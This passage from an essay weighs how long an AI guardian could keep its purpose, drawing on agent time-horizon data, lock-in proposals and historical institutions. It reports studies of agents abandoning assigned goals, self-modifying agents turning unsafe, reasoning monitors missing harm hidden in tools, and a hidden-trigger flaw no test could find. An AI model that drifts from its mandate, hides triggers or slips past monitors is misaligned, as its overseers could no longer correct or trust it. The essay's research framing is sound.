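However, METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow the agent through a single one. A mix of easy and hard tasks could therefore make a constant hazard seem to fall, as a mix of sturdy and fragile firms can. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this type of curve can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

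Zhao gets around this problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. The chance that two independent attempts both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task also squares the chance of success. Two attempts at a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. For the leading models, both attempts succeeded about as often as a single attempt at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

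The result isn't secure. In the newer of METR's two datasets, it loses statistical significance for every leading model when Zhao includes only tasks that people had completed while being timed. The result could also mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI agent. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that.

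### From 27 hours to a million years

AI agents are improving very quickly. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time is much more reliable.

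Here is what a 27-hour horizon would imply for a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year, under three of the curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data:

- With a constant hazard, the chance of success is about 10^−22.
- With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, it is about 1 in 10,000.
- With METR's type of curve, and an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, it is about 1 in 75.

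The curves also differ for short tasks, where an agent should be very reliable. Ord notes that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that the data can't show which curve is right. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that their dataset is too small to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success.

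Someone more optimistic could extrapolate the trend instead. If the hazard is constant, an agent would need a time horizon of about 6.6 million years to have a 90% chance of completing a million-year task. That is 31 doublings from 27 hours, which would take just over nine years at the current rate. But agents' time horizons have doubled only about five times since March 2025, and nobody could test an agent on tasks anywhere near that long.

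### Failing a task is not the same as ceasing to exist

It would be a mistake to compare the 27 hours with the average empire's 298 years. Unlike a collapsed empire, an AI agent that fails a task can try again a second later, because failure doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The 27 hours also refers to how long a person would take over a task, and an agent may take far more or less time.

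Retrying helps most when failures are detectable and independent. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. But AI agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. As Zhao reports, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A thousand copies of one model could therefore all miss the same engineered virus.

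Some tasks, such as stopping a plague that would kill everyone, also allow no second attempt. A guardian's hazard therefore depends on how often it faces such tasks, how often it fails them and how often something else corrects the failure in time.

Suppose a guardian faces ten such tasks a year. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it could have an uncaught failure on at most about 1 in 95 million tasks, on average. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 1.5 milliseconds or less.

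Most of the reliability would have to come from checks on the agent's work. If the agent failed 1 task in 100, and three independent layers of checking each missed 1 failure in 100, the chance of an uncaught failure on any given task would be 1 in 100 million, which just meets the requirement. But if all the layers used the same model and 1% of the agent's failures got past every layer, the guardian's hazard would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, and its half-life would be less than 700 years.

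## Can foresight and self-repair stop decay?

Unlike an empire, an AI guardian could store a copy of its original mind and ask it, even a million years later, whether the guardian still served its original purpose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think abilities like this would probably let an AI-run institution stop its goals from drifting. This is the best reason so far to expect a guardian to outlast every institution in the historical record. But the guardian would have to repair itself successfully many millions of times, and new knowledge can change its goals even when nothing has gone wrong.

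### Asking the original mind

Digital storage can preserve a guardian's original goals, but its working systems have to keep learning about the world, and learning may change what they pursue. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest how an institution could stay on course even if some of its systems drift:

1. Before the institution starts work, its founders spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an AI system, which they then store. When a new dilemma comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a ruling.
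2. For important decisions, the institution starts many fresh copies and gives them the evidence in different orders. If their rulings differ, something besides the facts is influencing them.
3. Systems that do routine work go back to a tested state as often as possible. A system that needs long experience, such as an engineer, works under copies with much less experience, which have to approve each new design.
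4. Many similar systems judge the same question, and the majority wins. If 11 systems each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about once in 3,400 questions.
5. If some argument keeps corrupting the systems that hear it, the institution builds simpler AI systems to recognise the argument and block it. It then settles the dilemma with an option that may not be the best but is definitely not catastrophic.

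Forethought compares the first step to letting the US Supreme Court question James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person about what the Constitution means.

Finnveden and colleagues think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether.

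"More likely than not" is well short of the 90% a guardian needs. If there is a 60% chance that drift is preventable, and a guardian would otherwise drift within a million years, then it has at most a 60% chance of lasting that long. The estimate is also about what an institution could do if it tried hard enough, and a guardian's builders might be too rushed to make that effort.

*Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* describes a more extreme kind of reset, in which a society of digital people could live in a virtual world programmed to restore itself whenever some key feature changed. Karnofsky finds this scary and says he is far from confident in his thinking about the subject. A guardian of biological people couldn't use this method, because after a plague it could restore its own software but not the people who had died.

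### Lock-in escape velocity

A guardian wouldn't need all these safeguards at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to stay stable for a few centuries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this pattern lock-in escape velocity. His example is the government described earlier, which uses each secure period to secure one twice as long.

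The government's chance of lasting forever is *e* raised to the power of minus its total hazard over all time. That chance is above zero if the total is finite, but if the total grows without limit, the government is certain to fail eventually, even if its hazard keeps falling.

Suppose a government's first period lasts 10 years and carries a 5% risk of failure, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the government survives, it will pass a million years during the seventeenth period.

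| Risk in each later period | Chance of lasting 17 periods | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth each time | 11% | 0 |
| Stays at 5% | 42% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 65% | 60% |
| Halves each time | 90% | 90% |

If an AI guardian has a steady 5% risk of failing each time its age doubles, its chance of surviving 17 doublings is 0.95^17, or 42%, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero with further doublings. The yearly hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to age, but the total hazard still grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. This is a form of the Lindy effect, and with a 50% risk per doubling it would be exactly Gott's rule.

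If each period is twice as long as the last and carries half the risk, the yearly hazard falls to a quarter with each doubling. The hazard is then roughly proportional to 1/age², so its total over all time is limited, just as the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never exceeds 1.65. If the risk in the first period is 5%, the chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which settles at about 90%.

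That would be hard to achieve. The seventeenth period would last 655,360 years, and the risk of failure during that entire time would have to be about 1 in 1.3 million. A single danger that nobody could reduce would also rule out lasting forever. If that danger had a 1 in 10 million chance of striking each year, it would reduce the chance of lasting a million years by only about 10%, but the chance of lasting 100 million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

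In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts objects that the example seems to hold the government's motives constant. A ruler's aims can change completely while it becomes steadily harder to remove. Escape velocity is therefore mainly an argument that a guardian would keep its power, and it gives much less reason to expect the guardian to keep using that power to protect people.

MacAskill also describes a benign version, in which the leading country pauses AI development for a month and then decides whether it needs longer. People could appoint a guardian on similar terms, renewing its mandate only if they were satisfied with it. But Watts points out, about another of MacAskill's examples, that a series of ever longer temporary arrangements can gradually become permanent. Goertzel's AI Nanny could become impossible to dismiss during its 200-year term.

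### What human founders achieved

Karnofsky notes that many emperors and dictators would probably have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Other founders planned for permanence more carefully and wrote down what they wanted.

Constitutions are the most ambitious of these plans, and most of them fail quickly. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. The US Constitution is a rare exception. It forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and the rule has held for 237 years. West Germany's founders went further in 1949 and banned any amendment affecting the principle of human dignity or the federal system. But such clauses bind only people who still obey the constitution, and a revolution can replace all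 of it at once.

Forethought counts the US founders as a possible success, because their liberal values have persisted for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. One important modification was the abolition of slavery, which came only with a constitutional amendment in 1865. The original Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808, and many of the framers owned slaves. If later Americans had been bound by rulings from preserved copies of the framers' minds, abolition might have come later or not at all. A guardian that always deferred to its original mind could likewise preserve its founders' worst mistakes.

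Monastic rules have lasted much longer. Benedict of Nursia wrote his in about 530, and monks and nuns still follow it, but their practice has repeatedly drifted from it. By the eleventh century the monks of Cluny spent so much time on church services that they did little of the manual labour the Rule requires. In 1098 a group of monks founded an abbey at Cîteaux to follow the Rule more strictly. Their order, the Cistercians, later grew rich, and in the 1660s another return to strictness began at the abbey of La Trappe.

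These reforms resemble the resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose. They worked partly because monks could still compare daily life with the original text, and partly because dissatisfied monks could leave and start another house. Nobody could do that under a singleton, so reformers would have to come from its own procedures. Benedict's rule is also an example selected for its success. The Irish monk Columbanus wrote a rule in about 600, and monasteries abandoned it within roughly two centuries.

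Perpetual trusts preserve money better than purposes. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young married tradesmen for 200 years, the same term as the AI Nanny's. Both funds lasted the full term, ending with nearly $5 million in Boston and about $2 million in Philadelphia. But apprenticeships died out, few borrowers met Franklin's conditions, and the managers moved most of the money out of these loans and into other investments.

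Many medieval English donors paid for chantries, where priests were supposed to pray for the donor's soul forever. In 1547 Parliament abolished more than 2,000 chantries and similar foundations. The donors had planned for dishonest priests and bad harvests, but not for a government that rejected the belief that such prayers helped the dead.

A guardian would have two advantages over all these founders: it could enforce its own rules, and its original mind could answer questions. Neither would have helped Franklin much. He could have told his managers what to do when apprenticeships ended, but he would have had to choose a new purpose, and his original purpose didn't determine what the new one should be.

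### Do AI agents keep their goals?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents based on language models stick to the goals people give them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as maximizing profits. As it traded over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions, but nobody told it to change its goal. The researchers ran each test 20 times with different random settings. They scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal fell below its level without this pressure.

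When the instructions stated only that the agent's goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely.

In a harder test, the agents had instructions to reduce emissions, but to start by maximizing profits for a while to build up the fund. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of maximizing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the hardest runs, though, it failed to sell a few of its old stocks. By the rule of three, 240 runs without a wrong purchase show only that the chance of such a purchase in a given run is probably below about 1 in 80.

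The agents may have drifted because they copied their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random text, the agent drifted more as the number of replaced replies grew. Filling the same space with a single repeated token had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

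Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that all the more recent models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. When these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued its mistakes, and some seemed to know the right goal but failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests, though most models recovered in a simulated emergency room.

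A guardian that regularly replaced its software would probably give each new version the old one's records, and the new version could pick up bad habits from them. Fresh copies that hadn't read the records would be safer judges, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, but they would know less about what was going on.

An agent can also drift towards values it learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. In one setting, the agent had instructions to skip a security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it violated it in all ten runs. Agents given the opposite instruction mostly followed it. If a guardian's written mandate conflicted with values it learned in training, repeated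 arguments against the mandate might gradually lead the guardian to abandon it.

A simpler cause of drift is forgetting. Agents on long jobs summarize their earlier text to save space. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that these summaries tend to drop standing rules, and that keeping a short fixed copy of the rules restored compliance. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this failure, where the goal has vanished from the agent's text, from one where the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. The two failures need different repairs, but a single drift score can't show which one has occurred.

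We can learn very little about a superintelligence from these results. The agents got their goals from a few sentences of instructions, whereas a guardian would probably acquire its goals in training. They nearly always chose between two simple options, the codebases in Saebo and colleagues' tests were small and the rules somewhat contrived, and the longest trading runs covered less than 20 simulated years. The improvement from one generation of models to the next is encouraging, but we can't use it to estimate the hazard of an unbuilt system over a period millions of times longer than any test.

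### Does adaptation cause rot?

Hanson objects that adapting can itself make a system harder to change. *Will World Government Rot?* gives the example of large programs, which programmers adjust to new hardware and extend with new features. Each change ties together parts that used to be separate, so the next change is harder to make. Programmers can tidy up the structure, which they call refactoring, but they nearly always end up discarding the program and writing a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified in the sixth century, and Napoleon later adapted the result.

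According to the same essay, a firm's risk of death doesn't seem to depend on its age, but older firms grow more slowly. If Hanson is right to call this rot, a constant hazard doesn't prove that an institution is staying healthy. In the table of doubling periods, rot would mean a risk that rises from one period to the next.

Resetting a guardian would remove the tangle, but also whatever the guardian had learned. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the work between a judge that stays unchanged and workers that adapt until they are replaced. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot, but leaves the question open.

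Experiments on AI agents that modify themselves give his worry some support. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal-assistant agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after each task with identical agents that couldn't. The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, against 35.7% for the others. But they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, while the unchanged agents never did. One agent had built a tool that hid private details only when asked.

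That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for cases in which the modified agent failed and its twin didn't. Across every task they tried during the search, the modified agent's failure rate was 32% and its twin's was 24%. The search also rewrote tasks to make failures more likely, so neither pair of figures shows how often such agents would fail in ordinary use.

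Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar effect without such a search. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of summarizing lessons from ordinary programming work. In two other models that trained themselves on tasks they had invented, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) adds that current alignment methods give limited protection against this kind of decay, since an agent's later experience can easily override them.

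These agents adapted in order to complete tasks and weren't rewarded for staying safe. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that measures drift during self-improvement and enforces fixed constraints. It reports better results with stable alignment on three types of task. So decay doesn't seem inevitable when something checks for it, at least over a few rounds of improvement. A guardian would have to keep up the checks for as long as it kept adapting.

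### Mistakes in the repairs

Every repair could also do damage. If a guardian reset its systems once a month, it would carry out 12 million resets in a million years. For a 90% chance that none of them caused a lasting, unnoticed error, each could have at most a 1 in 114 million chance of causing one, even if nothing else could go wrong. With daily resets, the limit would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. Resetting less often would leave more time for drift between resets.

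A reset also cannot correct a fault in the original. If the stored mind misunderstood its purpose in some rare situation, every fresh copy would make the same mistake, and a majority vote among the copies would confirm it. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, and it would eventually be disastrous, that fault alone accounts for the entire 10% risk of failure allowed for a guardian.

Finnveden and colleagues rely on testing to find faults like these. Guardians could place copies of themselves in simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the system they were testing would notice any flaw in the simulation that might reveal the test. They would lose that advantage when testing a more capable replacement for the guardian. Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving the guardian in small steps and giving several testers more computing time than each stronger system, in the hope that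 together they could still check its decisions.

Some situations are also impossible to simulate. A faulty system might behave well until it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check those factors instantly, but no tester could find them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and using interpretability tools, which are meant to read a system's goals and beliefs from its internal computations. They think institutions could probably develop good enough tools if they were willing to pay for them.

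Early monitors are far from that standard. Das and colleagues built one that reads an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the agents could modify only their tools and skills, it caught 55% of the harmful outputs, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool it uses causes harm.

The standard used for repair can go bad too. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) gives a simple model of an agent that improves itself by maximizing an internal score. A number ρ measures how closely that score matches the true goal, and it changes over time at the rate

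d*ρ*/d*t* ≈ −*γv*

where *v* is how fast the agent is changing and *γ* is a positive constant. The faster the agent changes, the sooner it learns to get high scores without achieving the goal. Once ρ falls too low, the model no longer guarantees any real improvement, and somebody has to refresh the score with new human data or a stronger outside check. This decay is an assumption of the model and not a measurement. But it identifies what a self-repairing guardian would need, which is a source of correction that doesn't change along with it. The stored original mind could play that part as long as it understood the cases it was judging.

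### Drift without a mistake

It might not understand them for long. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction can't prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly.

Goals depend on concepts, and learning can change what those concepts cover. A guardian whose goal is to protect humanity might find after 5,000 years that some people have edited their genes so heavily that they can't have children with anyone else, and that others exist only as software. It would have to decide which of them are human. Its original mind never made that decision, so checking the stored text wouldn't reveal the right answer.

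Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs that a system's values have drifted:

- Its wishes plainly contradict the original goal as the founders wrote it down.
- A less informed copy hears a fair summary of its reasoning and is sure that it has broken a rule it should never break.
- Its conclusions depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

These tests are useful, but the second would also reject some true discoveries. A doctor in 1840 who read a fair summary of modern hygiene, with its invisible creatures and constant handwashing, might have concluded that the writer was mad. A guardian that obeyed its least informed copy could likewise refuse to act against a real threat because the threat sounded absurd, but ignoring the copy would remove the guardian's protection against drift.

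Giving the copy a longer explanation helps only up to a point. If Madison had to rule on whether police may track a mobile phone, he would first need to learn about electricity, satellites and modern police forces. His teacher would choose the comparisons, and Madison might decide one way if the teacher compared the phone to a private letter and another way if the teacher compared it to a man walking down a public street. Using several copies with different teachers would show how much the comparison mattered, but not which comparison was right. The more Madison learned, the more his own views could also change, and the copy was meant to prevent that kind of change.

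Not all such change is bad. Finnveden and colleagues hope that many institutions would want reflection to influence their values. They also mention that all institutions willing to do ambitious philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep their original goals.

### Is stagnation an acceptable price?

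The surest way for an institution to avoid drift is to avoid anything new. It could stop investigating philosophical questions, then stop developing technology, and finally stop society from changing at all. Its original mind would then never face a dilemma it hadn't already considered. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that this could shorten the institution's life in other ways, for instance by leaving it unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

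A guardian has a more immediate problem, because its job is to deal with new threats. If it stopped learning while people went on inventing, it would soon face weapons it didn't recognise. It could try to freeze everyone else's research too, but diseases would keep evolving, and the guardian would have to recognise forbidden research to prevent it.

Slower learning might be a reasonable compromise. Suppose that a guardian learning at full speed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting each year and a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal failure to recognise a new threat, and that each halving of its learning speed halves the first risk and doubles the second. The safest speed is then a tenth of full speed, where each risk is 1 in 100,000. Stopping altogether would be the worst choice. Even at the safest speed, the combined yearly risk would be about 190 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting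 a million years, so the guardian would also need better ways to learn without drifting.

Stagnation would also harm the people the guardian protected. A freeze on progress in 1900 would have prevented nuclear weapons, but also antibiotics and the eradication of smallpox. If existential security means keeping humanity's future safe, a guardian that allowed no progress for a million years would give up much of what it was supposed to protect.

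A guardian could instead freeze only its purpose and its limits on the use of force, and keep learning about viruses, weapons and computers. This is probably the best version of the proposal, but it wouldn't completely separate goals from knowledge. The way the guardian applies a rule against harming people has to change whenever it learns of a new way to harm them or meets a new kind of person.

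## Are institutions, organisms or machines the closest comparison?

An AI guardian would govern like a state, copy itself like an organism and run on machines. If it had the same hazard rate as one of Ciliberti's empires, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 10^−1457. If it had the hazard rate of a typical fossil mammal species, the chance would be 73%. If its only danger were losing its data, and it kept four independent copies and replaced any it lost within the year, the chance would be 99%. All three calculations are correct, but they give different answers because each uses a different reference class.

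### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn raised this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In one of his examples, nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there become healthier. Both figures apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis who is deciding whether to go, and the figures don't show which one he should use.

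Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem in 1949, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that we should narrow a class only by features that affect the outcome. For example, a house's age affects its price, but its street number doesn't. The ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the new case. If that class is empty and the wider classes give conflicting statistics, Franklin calls the problem "unsolved".

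The ideal comparison class for an AI guardian would be earlier AI guardians, but there have been none. Changing what we mean by probability doesn't remove the problem of choosing a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of it. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which past cases should shape that belief.

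*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian.

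We can answer this question from these numbers, although Roth and Tolbert use it as an example of one that the data can't answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Knowing how the classes overlap settles the case. We don't have that knowledge about a guardian, because nothing has ever been both an empire and a machine.

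### Choosing the answer first

When several classes are available, people can pick the one that suits them. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her original risk look low. The company's lawyer will compare her with smokers, because she smokes, which makes it look high. Both lawyers will choose comparisons that sound reasonable, since a jury would dismiss an irrelevant one, such as women who own blue handbags.

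Even honest people can assume their conclusion when they argue about how long a guardian would last. People who distrust world government will naturally think of Rome, and people who work with computers will think of error-correcting codes. Each group can then quote a precise number, which makes its starting assumption look like a result.

Cheng's remedy, which comes from statistics, is for a court to treat two proposed classes as competing models and score them on how well they predict, with a penalty for complexity. A class that is too narrow picks up random noise, and one that is too broad ignores useful information. A court only needs to know which side's proposal is better, so it can use this method even though the method doesn't find the best possible class. But scoring requires cases with known outcomes, and nobody has yet seen an AI guardian fail or survive.

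### When base rates beat detailed reasoning

People who start from the record of similar cases tend to forecast better. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed the written reasons behind tens of thousands of forecasts in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Asked whether North Korea would test a missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted the date of the last such test. In the larger of two datasets, using comparison classes had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, the highest of any feature the researchers measured. In the other dataset, the correlation was 0.18.

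These correlations don't prove that comparison classes caused the accuracy. An experiment provides some support. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Comparison classes came first on the training checklist, but they were only one of its ten items.

Using many past cases also seems to work better than using one or two favourites. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found this in a study of private-equity investments, *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts listed past conflicts, rated how similar each was to a new one and matched their outcomes to the new one's possible outcomes. Their forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts were right 46% of the time, which is less than half but better than the 32% for experts without this method.

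All this evidence concerns fairly ordinary questions. The questions in Karvetski and colleagues' tournaments lasted from a few weeks to about a year. The researchers themselves say that detailed insight will sometimes beat a crude reference class that groups unlike cases.

In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, individual experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) couldn't beat two simple rules on the first 38 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One rule was that nothing would change, and the other was that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. But AI advanced quickly. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems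 went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%.

We also can't just trust the best forecasters, because in the same tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

The similarity of past cases matters more than their number. A speaker in the dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain* objects that the research on base rates studied cases almost as alike as tosses of the same coin, whereas his opponent is comparing processes with different internal mechanisms. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can have fewer cases and weaker similarities. He complains that people give analogies, and even gut feelings, the authority that reference classes have earned.

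By that standard, empires, species and hard disks are only analogies for an AI guardian. Ciliberti's 168 empires are a good basis for forecasting how long another empire would last, but a much weaker one for a guardian that no human runs.

### What a guardian shares with each

| Feature | Institutions | Organisms and species | Machines | AI guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Often a written one, which people reinterpret | None, though traits that aid reproduction persist | Whatever the designers chose | A stored mandate, which learning may reinterpret |
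| Ability to adapt | Moderate, through reform | Low for one animal, high for a lineage | Low without engineers | Probably high |
| Replaceable parts | Staff, though every newcomer is different | Many cells, and every member of a species | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Independent copies | Usually one | One for an animal, up to billions for a species | Often many, with shared flaws | Many, probably with shared flaws |
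| Competition | Usually strong | Usually strong | Between makers, not machines | Little or none |
| Foresight | Some | None in evolution | Only the designers' | Probably more than people have |
| Oldest example | The Catholic Church, nearly 2,000 years | Life, more than 3.5 billion years | The Voyager probes' computers, 49 years | None |

Counting the features an AI guardian shares with each class won't settle which is closest, because nobody knows how much each feature matters. Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome in the data. Researchers can apply that test within one class. Among fossil sea creatures, for example, those that lived in a wide range of environments tended to last longer. But applying it across classes would require a dataset that describes empires and hard disks in the same terms, and none exists.

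Institutions are the closest comparison in one respect. Unlike a hard disk, an institution can keep its power but change what it does with it, which is the failure a guardian's builders should fear most. Institutions also show that an organisation can be steadier than its members. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe in *AGI and Lock-in* that many human regimes are quite stable, even though the people who run them are far from fully committed to the regime's goals.

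But people ran every institution in the record, and people's goals change for reasons that may not all apply to a guardian. Finnveden and colleagues list four such reasons: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure and new information. A guardian wouldn't get hungry or old, but it would still learn, and today's AI agents sometimes yield to pressure from messages they receive. A fast guardian might also hear more new arguments in a week than a senate hears in a century. So we can't assume that it would change its purpose less often than an institution does.

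The case for organisms is that only fossils cover the length of time a guardian would have to serve, and that living things maintain themselves without an engineer. But lineages last because their copies vary and the unsuccessful ones die. Finnveden and colleagues explain that computer viruses wouldn't evolve by accident as biological diseases do, because digital error correction could reduce copying errors almost to zero. The same applies to a guardian's own copies. Perfect copying would make a guardian more like one enormous aspen clone than a lineage. It would protect the guardian from evolving a new purpose, but also prevent it from adapting the way life has for billions of years.

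The case for machines is that a guardian would be one, and that engineers can work out a machine's hazard from its parts and test the result, while historians have to guess from a list of endings. But the most impressive figures for machines come from calculations. The actual record is only decades long, and outside engineers did most of the repairs in it. No machine has yet had to decide what its own purpose meant, or hold power against people who wanted to take it away.

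If we had to compare the whole guardian to a single class, institutions would be the least bad choice, because their record includes every kind of failure that matters. But conquest and succession disputes contribute so much to an empire's risk of collapse that the resulting lifespan estimate would still mean little.

Dividing the cases into institutions, organisms and machines may also be a mistake. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson contrasts systems that decay, such as single animals and firms, with systems that keep renewing themselves, such as whole biospheres and industries with many different firms. Living things and human organisations appear in both groups. The renewing systems all have many competing parts, so a failed part makes room for a better one. Industries innovate much less once a few firms dominate them.

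On that view, a singleton is among the things that decay, regardless of its hardware. Hanson asks which side global governance is on but doesn't answer. His division is a useful warning, but it doesn't include hazard rates. The systems on the healthy side also have no purpose to preserve, so an industry, for example, can thrive even if every firm that founded it goes bankrupt.

### A class for each way of failing

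We could instead stop looking for one class and match a different class to each way the guardian could fail.

| How the guardian fails | Comparison | What the comparison suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses its memory | Digital storage | Repaired copies can last almost indefinitely if they fail independently | Electronic storage is less than a century old |
| It loses its hardware | Power grids and computer networks | Local failures are common, and shared faults do the most damage | The records cover outages, not permanent loss |
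| Its purpose changes | States, charities and religious orders | A purpose can change within decades while the organisation continues | Nobody has measured how often this happens |
| It fails to adapt | Species | A species may last a million years or more | Most species faced much slower change |

This makes each comparison fairer. We can't learn anything about error-correcting codes from the fall of Venice, or infer from the codes' reliability that a guardian will interpret its mandate correctly. People who disagree about the guardian might also find that they disagree about only one row.

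Matching also shows where safety work would help. If each year a guardian had a 1 in 100 million chance of losing its memory and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its purpose, better storage would make almost no difference to how long it lasted.

Three of the four matches seem reasonable to me, but I would change the last one. A guardian would have to keep up with inventors, who work much faster than most environments change. Firms that face a new technology are a closer comparison. Kodak, which had made its fortune from film, filed for bankruptcy in 2012 even though one of its engineers had built an early digital camera in 1975. The company saw the threat before almost anyone else, so foresight alone isn't enough. A species can't foresee anything, so its record contains no failures of this kind.

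Matching each failure to a comparison class doesn't remove the danger of choosing a convenient class. It could make it worse, because three candidate classes for each of four failures give 81 possible combinations to choose from. The best protection is to write down the matches, with reasons, before looking up any hazard rates.

### Failures that cause other failures

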